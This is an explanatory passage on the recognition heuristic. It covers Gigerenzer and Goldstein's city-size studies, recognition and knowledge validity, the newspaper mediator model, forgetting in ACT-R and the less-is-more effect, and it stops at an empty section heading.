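# The recognition heuristic: are heuristics approximations to rational choice, and how are they learned?

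## Rational choice, limited minds and what a heuristic is

The recognition heuristic is a rule of thumb for questions such as whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. A person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer put this question to about a dozen Americans and Germans. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego, which was the larger city at the time (San Antonio has since overtaken it). Every German had heard of San Diego, and about half of them had never heard of San Antonio. The Americans knew both names, so they could not use the rule.

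A dozen people are too few to prove much, and the Germans who knew both cities also answered correctly, so they must have done so in some other way. Still, the example fits poorly with the common idea, which can be stated precisely, that more knowledge and more careful calculation should lead to better answers.

### The standard picture of rational choice

The standard picture of rational choice covers both what to believe and what to do, and it treats belief as a matter of degree. As Hanti Lin explains in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2022), someone who is 80% confident in a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it, and her credences in a full set of rival possibilities should add up to 1. When she gets new evidence, she should revise them by Bayes's rule, which combines how likely she thought a possibility was beforehand with how well it predicts the evidence.

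A problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the 1970s illustrates the rule. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue? If 100 such accidents involved 85 Green cabs and 15 Blue ones, in line with their shares of the city's cabs, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the Blue cabs and mistake 17 of the Green cabs for Blue. He would therefore say "Blue" 29 times and be right 12 times, so the probability is 12/29, or about 0.41.

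For action, the rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In symbols, with $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u(x_i)$ for its value (economists say "utility"),

$$V = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i).$$

If value is simply money, a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 euros and winning 20 is worth 5 euros on average. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the gamble is worth nothing on average.

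Why should anyone choose this way? The best-known argument is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out in terms of three conditions on a person's preferences:

- She can rank all the options, and her ranking never runs in a circle.
- She finds no option infinitely better than another, so a large enough change in the probabilities can always offset a difference in value.
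- If she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after someone mixes both with the same chance of some third thing.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising a sum of the kind above. To decide whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger, she should recall everything she knows about both cities, work out the probability that each is larger, and name the more probable one.

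### Simon's reply

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, thought that real people could rarely choose this way. In his prize lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he traced this doubt to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together, and they kept quarrelling over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervising the children. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should shift money between the two until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. The managers couldn't do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. They also disagreed about what a playground was for. One saw it as a patch of green in a grey city, and the other as a place for children to play with adults on hand.

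Simon came to see this as a small part of a general problem. The classical model requires a person to know every available option and its consequences, to be sure of how she values those consequences now and later, and to compare them all on one scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do, or could do, these computations in choices of any complexity. For example, he estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. When he looked for a line leading to a clearly won position rather than for the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried.

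Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. A person sets an aspiration level, meaning a standard for what would be good enough, looks at options as they turn up, and takes the first that meets it. Simon's example is someone selling a house who receives offers one at a time and will accept 15,000 dollars or more. The optimal acceptance price each day equals what the seller can expect to get if she keeps the house that day and prices it optimally from the next day on. To calculate this, she needs the probabilities of all the offers she might receive on every later day. Simon's seller doesn't know these probabilities, so she starts with a high price, watches what comes in, and adjusts until she gets an offer she can accept. In general, aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so the search tends to end.

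Simon at first treated satisficing as an approximation to the classical ideal. He wrote that actual human rationality is at best an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the global kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him on people who satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize". In his Nobel lecture, however, he described two ways of coping with a problem that is too hard to solve exactly. One can find the best solution to a simplified version of it, or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic version, and neither is better in general. Simon had helped to design a rule for scheduling factory production under uncertain demand. The exact problem was too hard to compute, so his team assumed that all costs followed quadratic curves, which made the best rule easy to find. That rule was optimal for the simplified problem but at most satisfactory for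 the real one. So a person who optimises may also be approximating, but at an earlier stage, when she builds her model of the problem.

Some economists responded by including the time and effort of searching and thinking in the calculation, an idea close to what researchers now call resource rationality. Simon objected that the person choosing must then estimate how much time and effort further search would take and how much it would help, when the situation was already too complicated for her.

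### Three uses of the word "heuristic"

The rules people use in place of full calculation are called heuristics, but writers have meant quite different things by the word. It comes from the Greek for discovering. The psychologist Karl Duncker applied it in the 1930s to strategies such as looking around and inspecting the problem, and the mathematician George Polya used it similarly for ways of getting started on a problem one does not know how to solve. In this usage, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer date from the early 1800s to about 1970, heuristics are indispensable aids to discovery for problems that logic and probability theory cannot handle.

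Tversky and Kahneman gave the word "heuristic" a more negative meaning. They presented versions of the cab problem to several hundred people, and the most common answer was 0.8, the reliability of the witness. These people had apparently ignored how rare Blue cabs are. Tversky and Kahneman explained many such errors by heuristics. One is representativeness, in which a person judges how probable something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. Goldstein and Gigerenzer complain that explanations of this kind all take a method that statisticians consider optimal, delete some of its steps, and propose that the mind carries out the rest. Heuristics defined this way are almost bound to look like defective versions of the optimal method.

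Researchers disagree about how bad these errors are. In a related task, participants judge from a short description whether a person is an engineer or a lawyer, and they also tend to neglect how common each profession is in the group. The neglect disappeared when Gigerenzer and two colleagues let participants draw the descriptions blindly from an urn, which showed them that the sampling was random. This suggests that some participants in the original studies had doubted this, though it does not explain every result of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kahneman and Tversky regarded their dispute with Gigerenzer as largely about words.

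Gigerenzer's group uses "heuristic" for a decision strategy that ignores part of the available information. The definition leaves open whether the strategy succeeds, which depends on where a person uses it. In *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) require a heuristic to be specific enough to run on a computer. It must specify how a person searches for information, when she stops and how she then decides. By this standard, "representativeness" is only a label. They also suppose that people have a collection of such strategies, the adaptive toolbox, because no single one suits every task. They call the fit between a strategy and its environment ecological rationality. They take this idea from Simon, who compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's computing ability as the other. Understanding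 how people decide requires studying both.

### One pair of cities, three strategies

The task that Gigerenzer and Goldstein made standard is a paired comparison, in which a person decides which of two cities has more inhabitants. Population is the criterion, the unknown quantity the person is judging. She has to rely on cues, which are known features statistically related to the criterion. For example, having a team in Germany's top football league is a cue, because cities with such a team tend to be large.

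Cues differ in how far one can trust them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, took as their reference class, the set from which the pairs come, the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. These make 3,403 pairs. To find the validity of the football cue, take only the pairs in which one city has a team and the other does not. If the city with the team is larger in $C$ of these pairs and smaller in $W$, the cue's validity is

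$$v = \frac{C}{C + W},$$

which comes to .87. High validity does not make a cue useful very often. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, but only Berlin is the capital, so the cue helps with just 82 of the 3,403 pairs.

Now compare Essen and Bremen on four of the cues in their data.

| Cue | Validity | Essen | Bremen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former exposition site | .91 | yes | no |
| Team in the top football league | .87 | no | yes |
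| State capital | .77 | no | yes |
| In the industrial belt | .56 | yes | no |

A person could use these facts in at least three ways:

- **Weighted additive strategy.** She multiplies each cue by a weight, here its validity, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and adds up the results. Essen gets .91 + .56 = 1.47 and Bremen gets .87 + .77 = 1.64. She answers Bremen.
- **Tallying.** She counts the cues in favour of each city and ignores their validities. The score is two each, so she has to guess.
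- **Take-the-best.** She checks the cues in order of validity and decides by the first one that distinguishes the cities. Essen was an exposition site and Bremen was not, so she answers Essen and never looks at the other three cues.

Essen is the right answer, with 626,973 inhabitants to Bremen's 551,219 in the data. In the full version of take-the-best, the person first checks whether she recognises the two cities. If she recognises only one, she picks it. She turns to the list of other cues only if she recognises both.

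The weighted additive strategy is compensatory, because Bremen's football team and its status as a state capital together make up for Essen's exposition. Tallying is compensatory too. Take-the-best is noncompensatory, because no number of less valid cues can overturn the first one that distinguishes the cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein acknowledge that this breaks one classical condition, that a difference can always be offset. But adding up weighted cues can give the same answer as take-the-best. Wang and colleagues give the example of weights that keep halving (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), where every weight is larger than all the later ones together. With those weights, the weighted additive strategy scores Essen 1.125 and Bremen 0.75, so it chooses Essen, as take-the-best does.

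The disagreement depends on the choice of four cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine, and one of the others is whether a city's licence plates carry a single letter (validity .75), which is true of Essen but not Bremen. With that cue added, all three strategies favour Essen. So this pair shows how the strategies can disagree, but it isn't evidence about which is better.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of cities. Take-the-best gave 65.8% correct answers on average, as did a weighted additive strategy that, like the one above, counted only the yeses. Tallying gave 65.6%, and multiple regression, a standard statistical method for finding the best weights, gave 65.7%. Take-the-best needed on average fewer than a third of the available facts. These results come from one set of cities, and the near-tie can be read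 in two ways. Take-the-best may be an approximation that saves effort and happens to lose almost no accuracy. Or it may be a good strategy in its own right, which even someone with unlimited time and computing power would have reason to use in some environments. How heuristics relate to rational choice depends on which reading is correct, and why.

Another question is where heuristics come from. To use take-the-best on Essen and Bremen, a person must already rank the exposition cue above the football-team cue, although their validities differ by only four percentage points. She may have learned each cue's validity from experience. Goldstein and Gigerenzer allow that the direction of the relation between recognition and the criterion could also be genetically coded. Even if she knew the cues' validities, she would still need to know whether to use take-the-best or tallying. It is also unclear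 how she could acquire either strategy if she started with neither.

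## The recognition heuristic and why recognition is informative

The recognition heuristic was originally the first step of take-the-best, and Goldstein and Gigerenzer later treated it as a separate strategy. If a person recognises one of two objects but not the other, she should "infer that the recognized object has the higher value with respect to the criterion".

A person using the recognition heuristic to judge which of two objects has the higher value on some criterion searches her memory only for whether she has met each name before, and doesn't try to recall anything else about it. She stops as soon as she finds that she knows one name and not the other, without working out whether more thought would help, and chooses the object she recognises. If she recognises both objects or neither, the rule gives no answer, and she has to use other knowledge or guess. If recognition goes with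 low values of the criterion, she picks the object she does not recognise.

### An experiment that went wrong

The recognition heuristic came out of a failed experiment, which Hoffrage (2011) describes first-hand in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*. Hoffrage was in Gigerenzer's group, writing a dissertation about confidence. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The group's theory predicted that overconfidence would disappear, even on hard questions, if researchers drew the questions at random from a defined set. To test this, Hoffrage needed one hard set of questions and one easy set.

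He gave 56 people, mostly students at the University of Constance, 100 pairs of German cities and 100 pairs of American ones. The pairs matched by rank, so if one German pair consisted of the 10th and 30th largest cities, one American pair did too. The participants got 75.7% right on the German cities and 76.0% on the American ones, even though the American questions should have been much harder for Germans. They felt more confident about the German cities. Twenty-nine did better on the American cities, 22 did better on the German ones, and five did equally well on both.

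A gap of 0.3 percentage points means little in itself, but the group was surprised that greater knowledge of Germany had brought no advantage. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) recall in *The recognition heuristic* that they puzzled over this for days. Then Anton Kühberger, a colleague in Salzburg, pointed out that the students had never heard of many of the American cities and could use that fact, because an unfamiliar American city was probably a small one. The students could rarely reason this way about German cities because they knew nearly all the names. The group had listed familiarity with a name as a cue to city size in a 1991 article but had not made the connection.

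### What counts as recognising a name

Hoffrage could not test Kühberger's explanation with his existing data, so he ran another experiment with 60 students in Salzburg. They sorted American cities into those they knew something about, those they knew only by name and those they had never heard of. Goldstein and Gigerenzer distinguish the same three levels and call objects at the middle level "merely recognized". They illustrate this level with the Scottish verb to tartle, which means to recognise a face without being able to remember anything else about the person. The recognition heuristic distinguishes only between names a person has never come across and all others, so someone who grew up in San Diego and someone who has only heard the name both recognise it.

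Recognition can survive when other kinds of memory fail. One policeman had such severe amnesia that he struggled to identify his wife and his mother. When researchers showed him pairs of photographs, each with one famous and one unknown person, he picked out the famous person as accurately as healthy people did, but he had trouble recalling anything about the people he picked. Recognition also has a very large capacity. The psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each, and two days later they could tell an old picture from a new one in 83% of pairs.

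The rule treats a city the student knows something about the same as one she knows only by name. Hoffrage calculated how often each kind was larger than a city she had never heard of. Among the 75 largest American cities, the figure was 87.5% for cities she knew something about and 70.1% for those she knew only by name. The difference should affect her confidence but not her answer, because the recognised city is more likely to be larger in both cases. Further knowledge could change her answer only if it counted against the city she recognises.

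Treating recognition as yes-or-no also simplifies how memory works. When Hoffrage showed students only the 32 largest cities, they said they had never heard of 19% of them. Students who saw the same 32 cities mixed with 43 smaller ones said this of only 10% of the 32. People apparently adjust their standard for "never heard of" to the other names on the list. Whether a name counts as recognised also depends on the question. Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, give the example of a German who knows Paris in France but not Paris in Tennessee. On a test about American cities, she may rightly treat Paris as a name she does not recognise.

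The recognition heuristic is easily confused with two other rules based on memory. The availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1973, relies on how easily examples come to mind, or on how many do. Someone using it to judge whether cancer or stroke is more common might recall and count the people she knows who have had each, so she needs to have heard of both. The fluency heuristic, which the psychologists Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2005, also requires a person to recognise both objects, and she picks the one she recognises faster.

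Gigerenzer and Goldstein illustrate the difference with a bet on a tennis match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. A person who has heard only of Roddick can use the recognition heuristic. If she has heard of both players but knows nothing else about them, she can bet on the one whose name she recognized faster. If she also remembers their rankings and past results, she can use take-the-best or tallying. By 2010 Roddick had won 24 of the 25 sets the two had played, so a person who had heard only of him would have bet on the right player without knowing their record.

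### How often recognition points the right way

The usefulness of the rule depends on how often the recognised object really does have the higher value. Take all pairs in a reference class in which a person recognises exactly one object. If the recognised object has the higher criterion value in $R$ of them and the lower value in $W$, the recognition validity is

$$\alpha = \frac{R}{R + W}.$$

This is the formula for the validity of any cue, applied to recognition. A value of .5 is no better than a coin toss. Suppose that a country has five cities, and that a visitor has heard of three of them:

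| City | Inhabitants | Has the visitor heard of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 900,000 | yes |
| Brill | 700,000 | yes |
| Corvin | 500,000 | no |
| Dunmere | 300,000 | yes |
| Elsted | 100,000 | no |

The five cities make ten pairs. She recognises both cities in three pairs and neither in one, which leaves six where she can use the rule. The rule gives the right answer in five of the six and fails only for Dunmere and Corvin, so $\alpha = 5/(5+1)$, or about .83. Her success rate on the three pairs where she recognises both cities is measured separately, as the knowledge validity.

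Recognition validity depends on the person, the cities and the reference class. If the visitor hears of Corvin, the rule applies to four pairs and is right in all of them, so her α rises to 1. If she hears of Elsted instead, the rule is right in only two of four pairs, and α falls to .5. If the quiz covers only cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, Elsted drops out and α falls from .83 to .67. Hoffrage found a similar drop with real cities. For names that students merely recognised, the validity was about .70 among the 75 American cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants and .61 among the 32 with more than 400,000. One likely reason is that a wider class contains more pairs far apart in size.

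To see how α varies between topics, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 20 residents of Berlin which names they recognised in ten areas of general knowledge. The average α was .95 for the ten largest Indian cities, .87 for the 20 largest French cities and .85 for the ten highest mountains. It was lower for the ten longest rivers (.69), the ten largest American banks (.68) and the ten largest seas (.64). A list of ten objects gives at most 25 pairs in which a person recognises exactly one, so a single famous or obscure name can shift these figures considerably. Still, all ten averages were above .5.

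### How city size gets into people's heads

Most people have never seen a table of city populations, but whether they have heard of a city can still be a clue to its size. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain this with a mediator, something in the environment that reflects the criterion (here, population) and also reaches people's senses. Newspapers, for example, write more about large cities, and people are more likely to have heard of places that newspapers often write about.

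They tested this with German and American cities of more than 100,000 inhabitants. For each German city, they counted the articles that mentioned it in the *Chicago Tribune* between 1985 and 1997 (Berlin had 3,484) and asked 67 Chicago residents whether they had heard of it. For the American cities, they did the same with about two years of the German weekly *Die Zeit* and 30 students in Salzburg. The correlations below run from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one.

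| Correlation between | German cities, *Chicago Tribune* | American cities, *Die Zeit* |
|---|---|---|
| population and newspaper mentions ("ecological correlation") | .70 | .72 |
| newspaper mentions and recognition ("surrogate correlation") | .79 | .86 |
| population and recognition | .60 | .66 |

In both countries, recognition correlated more strongly with newspaper coverage than with population. Large cities with little coverage, such as Essen, Dortmund and San Jose, had low recognition rates. An American who had heard of Bremen but not Essen, and who relied on recognition, would therefore wrongly judge Bremen to be larger.

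If newspapers were the only link between size and recognition, and the relations were linear, the correlation in the bottom row would be roughly the product of the two above it, or .55 for the German cities and .62 for the American ones. The actual correlations are slightly higher, which fits the fact that people also hear about cities from television, films and friends. The data don't show whether coverage makes cities better known, since editors may prefer to cover places their readers already know. The rule works in either case, as long as larger cities are better known.

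The mediator model also suggests where recognition should fail. According to Pachur and colleagues, people talk about diseases either because they are common or because they are deadly, and deadly diseases tend to be rare. A recognised infectious disease is therefore more common than an unrecognised one only about 60% of the time. Animals can likewise be well known because they are common, like pigeons, or partly because they are rare, like pandas. The validity of recognition also depends on the criterion. When the psychologist Rüdiger Pohl studied Swiss cities, recognition had a validity of .86 for their population but only .51 for their distance from Interlaken, near the middle of the country, since that distance doesn't affect how much people write about a city.

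Recognition can predict well even where rankings change fast and people stay famous after their success ends. At the 2003 Wimbledon tournament, choosing the player whose name German amateur players recognised identified the winner in 73% of the matches where the heuristic applied. Two official rankings predicted 66% and 68% of matches, and the tournament's seedings 69%. This comparison may overstate recognition's advantage, because a match between a famous player and an obscure one is probably easier to predict than most. At the 2004 European football championship, recognition by laypeople would have given 71% correct forecasts, well below the 85% and 89% from two rankings of the teams.

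### Why some forgetting helps

A newspaper reader will eventually come across the names of small cities too. If she remembered them all, she would recognise every city and could never use the heuristic. Tomlinson, Marewski and Dougherty (2011) point out in *Four challenges for cognitive research on the recognition heuristic* that the heuristic starts from the output of memory and does not model how recognition arises.

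Schooler and Hertwig filled this gap by combining the heuristic with ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. In ACT-R, each memory has an activation, which rises the more often a person meets the item and falls with the time since she last met it. Schooler, in *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans*, gives a stripped-down version. Leaving aside the influence of the current situation, activation is

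$$A = L \ln F - D \ln T,$$

where $F$ is the number of encounters, $T$ is the number of days since the last one, $L$ is a learning rate and $D$ is a rate of decay. A person recognises a name if its activation is above some threshold.

Schooler's example uses three South African cities. Suppose that in one year a person comes across Cape Town (3.4 million inhabitants) 127 times, Durban (3.1 million) 90 times and Tembisa (500,000) four times. Set $L$ to 1 and the threshold to 1.5, and suppose at first that she forgets nothing, so $D$ is 0. The activations are 4.8, 4.5 and 1.4. She recognises Cape Town and Durban but not Tembisa, and correctly infers from the rule that both are larger than Tembisa. After a second year like the first, she has come across Tembisa eight times, and its activation is 2.1. She now recognises all three cities, so she can't use the rule.

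Now suppose that she forgets, with $D$ at .2, and last heard of Tembisa 90 days ago. Its activation is $\ln 8 - 0.2 \times \ln 90$, or about 1.2, which is below the threshold. The activations of Cape Town and Durban would stay above 4 even if she hadn't heard of them for 90 days either. She therefore no longer recognizes Tembisa, the one name it was useful not to know, and the rule works again. With much stronger decay she would forget all three names and have to guess, which is why only a moderate amount of forgetting helps.

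With these numbers, the benefit doesn't last. After a third year, Tembisa would have 12 mentions and an activation of about 1.6, again above the threshold. Faster decay would delay this longer. The example shows how forgetting could keep recognition informative, but we can't tell from three hand-picked cities how much forgetting contributes to this in real memory.

### Where the rule is supposed to apply

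Gigerenzer and Goldstein list three conditions under which they expect the heuristic to describe how people judge:

- Recognition validity is well above .5.
- People draw on memory rather than on facts that someone has put in front of them.
- They came to recognise the objects in ordinary life, not during the experiment.

The condition about memory is needed because people cannot recall cues about a city they have never heard of, such as whether it has a football team. They can learn such cues if an experimenter gives them a table of facts about unfamiliar cities, just as they can read the box of a product they have never seen. Recognition could then be one cue among several. The condition about ordinary life is needed because a name that someone read on an experimenter's list an hour ago did not reach her through newspapers or conversation, so recognising it is weak evidence of the city's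 size.

In 2011 Gigerenzer and Goldstein added two preconditions. There must be a reference class, such as the 128 players in the men's singles at Wimbledon, because α cannot be estimated without one. The pairs must also be a fair sample from that class. When the two researchers asked audiences outside the United States whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, some people who had never heard of Milwaukee chose it because they suspected a trick question. If someone has picked a pair because the obvious answer is wrong, a high α for American cities in general does not make recognition a reliable guide to that pair.

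These restrictions make sense given the mediator model, and the 2002 definition of α already referred to a reference class. But they make the rule harder to refute. By 2011 several experiments had produced evidence against it, and a critic can fairly ask whether anyone would have ruled those experiments out before seeing the results. In practice, a person who doesn't know the populations also can't calculate her own α, so she needs another way to learn whether to trust recognition.

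### Three hard cases

Chernobyl is famous for its nuclear disaster, not its size. Someone who follows the rule will wrongly pick it over a larger Ukrainian city she has never heard of. One such error is not in itself an objection to the rule, because in a quiz on Ukrainian cities in general it adds only one to $W$, and α may still be high. But the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer paired Chernobyl and other places known for special reasons with cities he had made up, and no real reference class contains such pairs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore place his test outside the rule's domain.

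Suppose a person taking an ordinary quiz on city populations knows exactly why she has heard of Chernobyl. This tells her nothing definite about its population, but it is a good reason to distrust recognition when she compares Chernobyl with a city she hasn't heard of. Gigerenzer and Goldstein say that a user of the recognition heuristic ignores further cues but may consider whether recognition is valid for the task. It isn't clear whether her knowledge of the disaster counts as a cue or as evidence about validity. If it is a cue, she has to ignore it and pick Chernobyl. If it is evidence about validity, she may set the heuristic aside, but then it is hard to predict when anyone will use it.

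Advertising poses a different problem, because it can make a name familiar without changing the product. The photographer Oliviero Toscani ran a campaign for the clothing company Benetton with shocking pictures, such as a man dying of AIDS, that conveyed nothing about the clothes. By his own account, the company's name became one of the five best known in the world. People saw these advertisements in ordinary life, so the condition about natural recognition holds, but such advertising weakens the link between quality and publicity. Recognition may still be a good guide to which company is bigger, since big companies can afford more advertising, but a poor guide to whose clothes last longer.

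Goldstein and Gigerenzer had 16 Munich residents answer questions about American cities once a week for four weeks. In the last session, some questions paired a city that the participant had first come across in the experiment with one that was new to them. Participants chose the city from the earlier sessions 74% of the time, so mere repetition in a laboratory had affected their judgements of size.

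Finally, people sometimes recognize an object and also know that it ranks low on the criterion. Most people have heard of leprosy, and many also know that it has nearly disappeared. They can work out whether leprosy or an unfamiliar disease is more common without relying on recognition. Pachur and colleagues hold that the heuristic does not apply when a person has such conclusive knowledge of the criterion. Knowing that Saarbrücken has 190,000 inhabitants is not conclusive, because it doesn't tell anyone whether an unfamiliar German city is larger or smaller, so the heuristic still applies.

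This exemption seems to conflict with part of the original paper. Goldstein and Gigerenzer wrote in 2002 that people might recognise an object because its criterion value is small, and that the heuristic would still predict that they choose it. The same paper also sets aside questions that people can answer by deduction from what they know for certain. The two statements are compatible if the prediction covers only people who are unsure how small the object is. The heuristic would then predict that someone who vaguely remembers that a town is "quite small" will still judge it larger than a town she has never heard of.

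## When recognising fewer objects gives more correct answers

A person can use the recognition heuristic only when she recognises one of the two objects and not the other. Learning another name can therefore lower her score, if the heuristic is more accurate than the method she uses when she recognises both. Psychologists call it a less-is-more effect when people who recognise fewer objects give more correct answers. Goldstein and Gigerenzer worked out when the heuristic should produce this effect.

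### The expected score

Suppose a quiz covers every possible pair of $N$ objects, and a person recognises $n$ of them. The pairs are of three kinds:

- **She recognises one object.** There are $n(N-n)$ of these pairs. She follows the rule and is right in a share α of them.
- **She recognises neither.** There are $(N-n)(N-n-1)/2$ of these. She guesses and is right half the time.
- **She recognises both.** There are $n(n-1)/2$ of these. She uses whatever else she knows and is right in a share β, the knowledge validity.

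Adding up the correct answers and dividing by the total number of pairs, $N(N-1)/2$, gives her expected score:

$$f(n) = \frac{2n(N-n)\,\alpha + (N-n)(N-n-1)\,\tfrac{1}{2} + n(n-1)\,\beta}{N(N-1)}.$$

The visitor who had heard of three of a country's five cities had an α of 5/6. If her β is .6, she can expect 5 correct answers from the six pairs where she recognises one city, 0.5 from the one pair where she recognises neither, and 1.8 from the three pairs where she recognises both, for a total of 7.3 out of 10. If she had heard of all five cities and β were still .6, she could expect only 6.

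Goldstein and Gigerenzer give the example of three Parisian sisters who must take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has never heard of any of them. The middle sister has picked up 50 names from her parents' guests, and the eldest has studied and recognises all 100. α is .8 for the middle sister, and β is .6 for both the middle and eldest sisters. The test has 4,950 possible pairs of cities.

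| Sister | Expected correct, one city recognised | Expected correct, neither recognised | Expected correct, both recognised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest (0 cities) | no such pairs | 2,475 of 4,950 | no such pairs | 50% |
| Middle (50 cities) | 2,000 of 2,500 | 612.5 of 1,225 | 735 of 1,225 | 67.6% |
| Eldest (100 cities) | no such pairs | no such pairs | 2,970 of 4,950 | 60% |

The middle sister is right on 80% of 2,500 pairs, compared with the eldest's 60%, which gains her 500 correct answers. She loses about 122 on the 1,225 pairs where she has to guess. With these values of α and β, the score peaks at about 68.1% for someone who recognises 60 cities. Anyone who recognises between 20 and 99 can expect to beat the eldest sister.

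### Why α has to exceed β

Goldstein and Gigerenzer find the top of this curve with calculus and conclude that a less-is-more effect occurs whenever α is greater than β, as long as both stay the same for every $n$. There is also a shorter way to see it. Compare someone who recognises all $N$ objects with someone who recognises all but one. They differ only on the pairs that include the missing object, which make up a share $2/N$ of the test. On those pairs the second person scores α and the first scores β, so

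$$f(N-1) - f(N) = \frac{2}{N}(\alpha - \beta).$$

If α is greater than β, failing to recognise just one name slightly raises the share of correct answers. With the sisters' numbers, the gain is 0.4 percentage points.

If α is not greater than β, nobody can score higher than a person who recognises every object. Every score is an average of α, β and one half, weighted by how common each kind of pair is. The person who recognises everything scores β, and no such average can exceed β when it is the largest of the three.

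The size of the effect depends heavily on β. The best possible score is about 8 points above the eldest sister's when β is .6, 2.6 points above it when β is .7, and no higher than hers when β is .8.

### A simulated learner

People's α and β change as they learn new names. To test whether the effect still occurs when they do, Goldstein and Gigerenzer wrote a program that learned, one at a time, the names of the 83 German cities from their earlier simulation. They asked 67 students in Chicago which cities they recognised and taught the program the best-known names first, beginning with Munich and then Berlin. After each new name, they tested the program on all possible pairs of cities.

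When the program had only city names to go on, its accuracy rose from 50% as it recognised more cities, then fell back to 50% when it recognised them all. The researchers then gave it facts about each city it recognised, which it used according to take-the-best. When it had data on which cities had been exposition sites, its accuracy still declined after it recognised 58 cities. When it also had data on which cities had a team in the top football league, it did worse recognising all 83 cities than recognising 23. Even with all nine cues, probably more information than any German has, it scored lower with all 83 cities than at 24 earlier points, although the curve was nearly flat by then.

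The simulation is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on holding α and β constant. It is less realistic about knowledge, because the program received every available fact about a city when it learned the name and none later. People who learn more names usually also learn more about the cities they already recognise. The simulation also assumes that the learner follows the rule, so it can't show whether people lose accuracy in this way.

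### Tests on people

Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 52 students at the University of Chicago 100 pairs drawn from the 22 largest American cities and 100 pairs from the 22 largest German ones. The students averaged 71.1% correct on the American pairs and 71.4% on the German pairs. Those whose recognition the researchers recorded had heard of about 12 of the 22 German cities, so they could use the recognition heuristic on roughly half the German pairs.

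A difference of 0.3 points is about 16 answers out of 5,200, which is no evidence that the students did better on German cities. But it is surprising that they did not do much worse, because nearly all of them could name the three largest American cities in order. Someone who knows only that and guesses the rest scores 63%, and someone who knows the top five in order scores 71%.

Hoffrage's German students had scored 0.3 points higher on American cities than on German ones, so it is hard to explain both studies' results by saying that one country's cities are easier to tell apart by size. The studies used different sets of cities, though, so the comparison isn't exact. Together they are decent evidence that recognition can make up for a great deal of missing knowledge, but weak evidence that less knowledge gives higher scores.

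Comparisons between groups give similar results. When 50 Turkish and 54 British students predicted the results of 32 English football matches, the Turkish students, who knew very little about English football, were right 63% of the time and the British students 66%. In 2009 the BBC asked listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, and 82% in London answered correctly, compared with 65% in New York. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this an informal replication, but it used only one pair of cities, and an earlier study had already shown that foreigners did better on that pair.

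The most direct test was the four-week study of 16 Munich residents, who learned new names during it. In the first session they saw the names of 75 large American cities, marked the ones they had heard of and wrote down each name as it would be spelled in German. They then judged 300 pairs of cities, and another 300 in each of the next two weeks. Goldstein and Gigerenzer expected that by the fourth week some of the new names would feel familiar, so participants could no longer use their ignorance of them. The fourth session repeated 100 questions in which the participant had initially recognised only one of the two cities.

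Accuracy on these questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. Participants chose the city they did not know in 9.6% of such cases at first and in 17.2% by the end, as one would expect if the new names had begun to feel familiar.

The statistical support for the drop is thin. The p-value of .04 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a fall in accuracy as a departure from chance. A two-tailed test gives about .09. The study also had no comparison group that came back without seeing the names again. The repeated questions were the ones where new familiarity could do the most harm, so the result is weak evidence of how participants' scores on a whole test would have changed. Unlike newspapers, the experiment made large and small cities equally familiar. Because this familiarity came from a laboratory, the study falls outside the conditions that Gigerenzer and Goldstein set for the heuristic.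 They describe the study as a way of exploring that boundary.

Another of their results supports the formula more strongly. Sixteen Chicago students had judged all pairs of the 30 largest German cities. The researchers rescored their answers as if the test had covered only the largest 29, then the largest 28, and so on down to two. Each time, they used the formula, with β set at .5, to predict whether average accuracy would rise or fall, and 26 of the 28 predictions were correct. These tests overlap heavily, so the predictions are not independent, and any strategy that usually picks the recognised city would produce much the same pattern.

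This last difficulty applies to less-is-more effects in general. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2011) point out in *The beauty of simple models* that observing the effect does not show that people used the recognition heuristic, because simulations of tallying and regression also produce it when they include recognition as a cue.

### People who recognise more also know more

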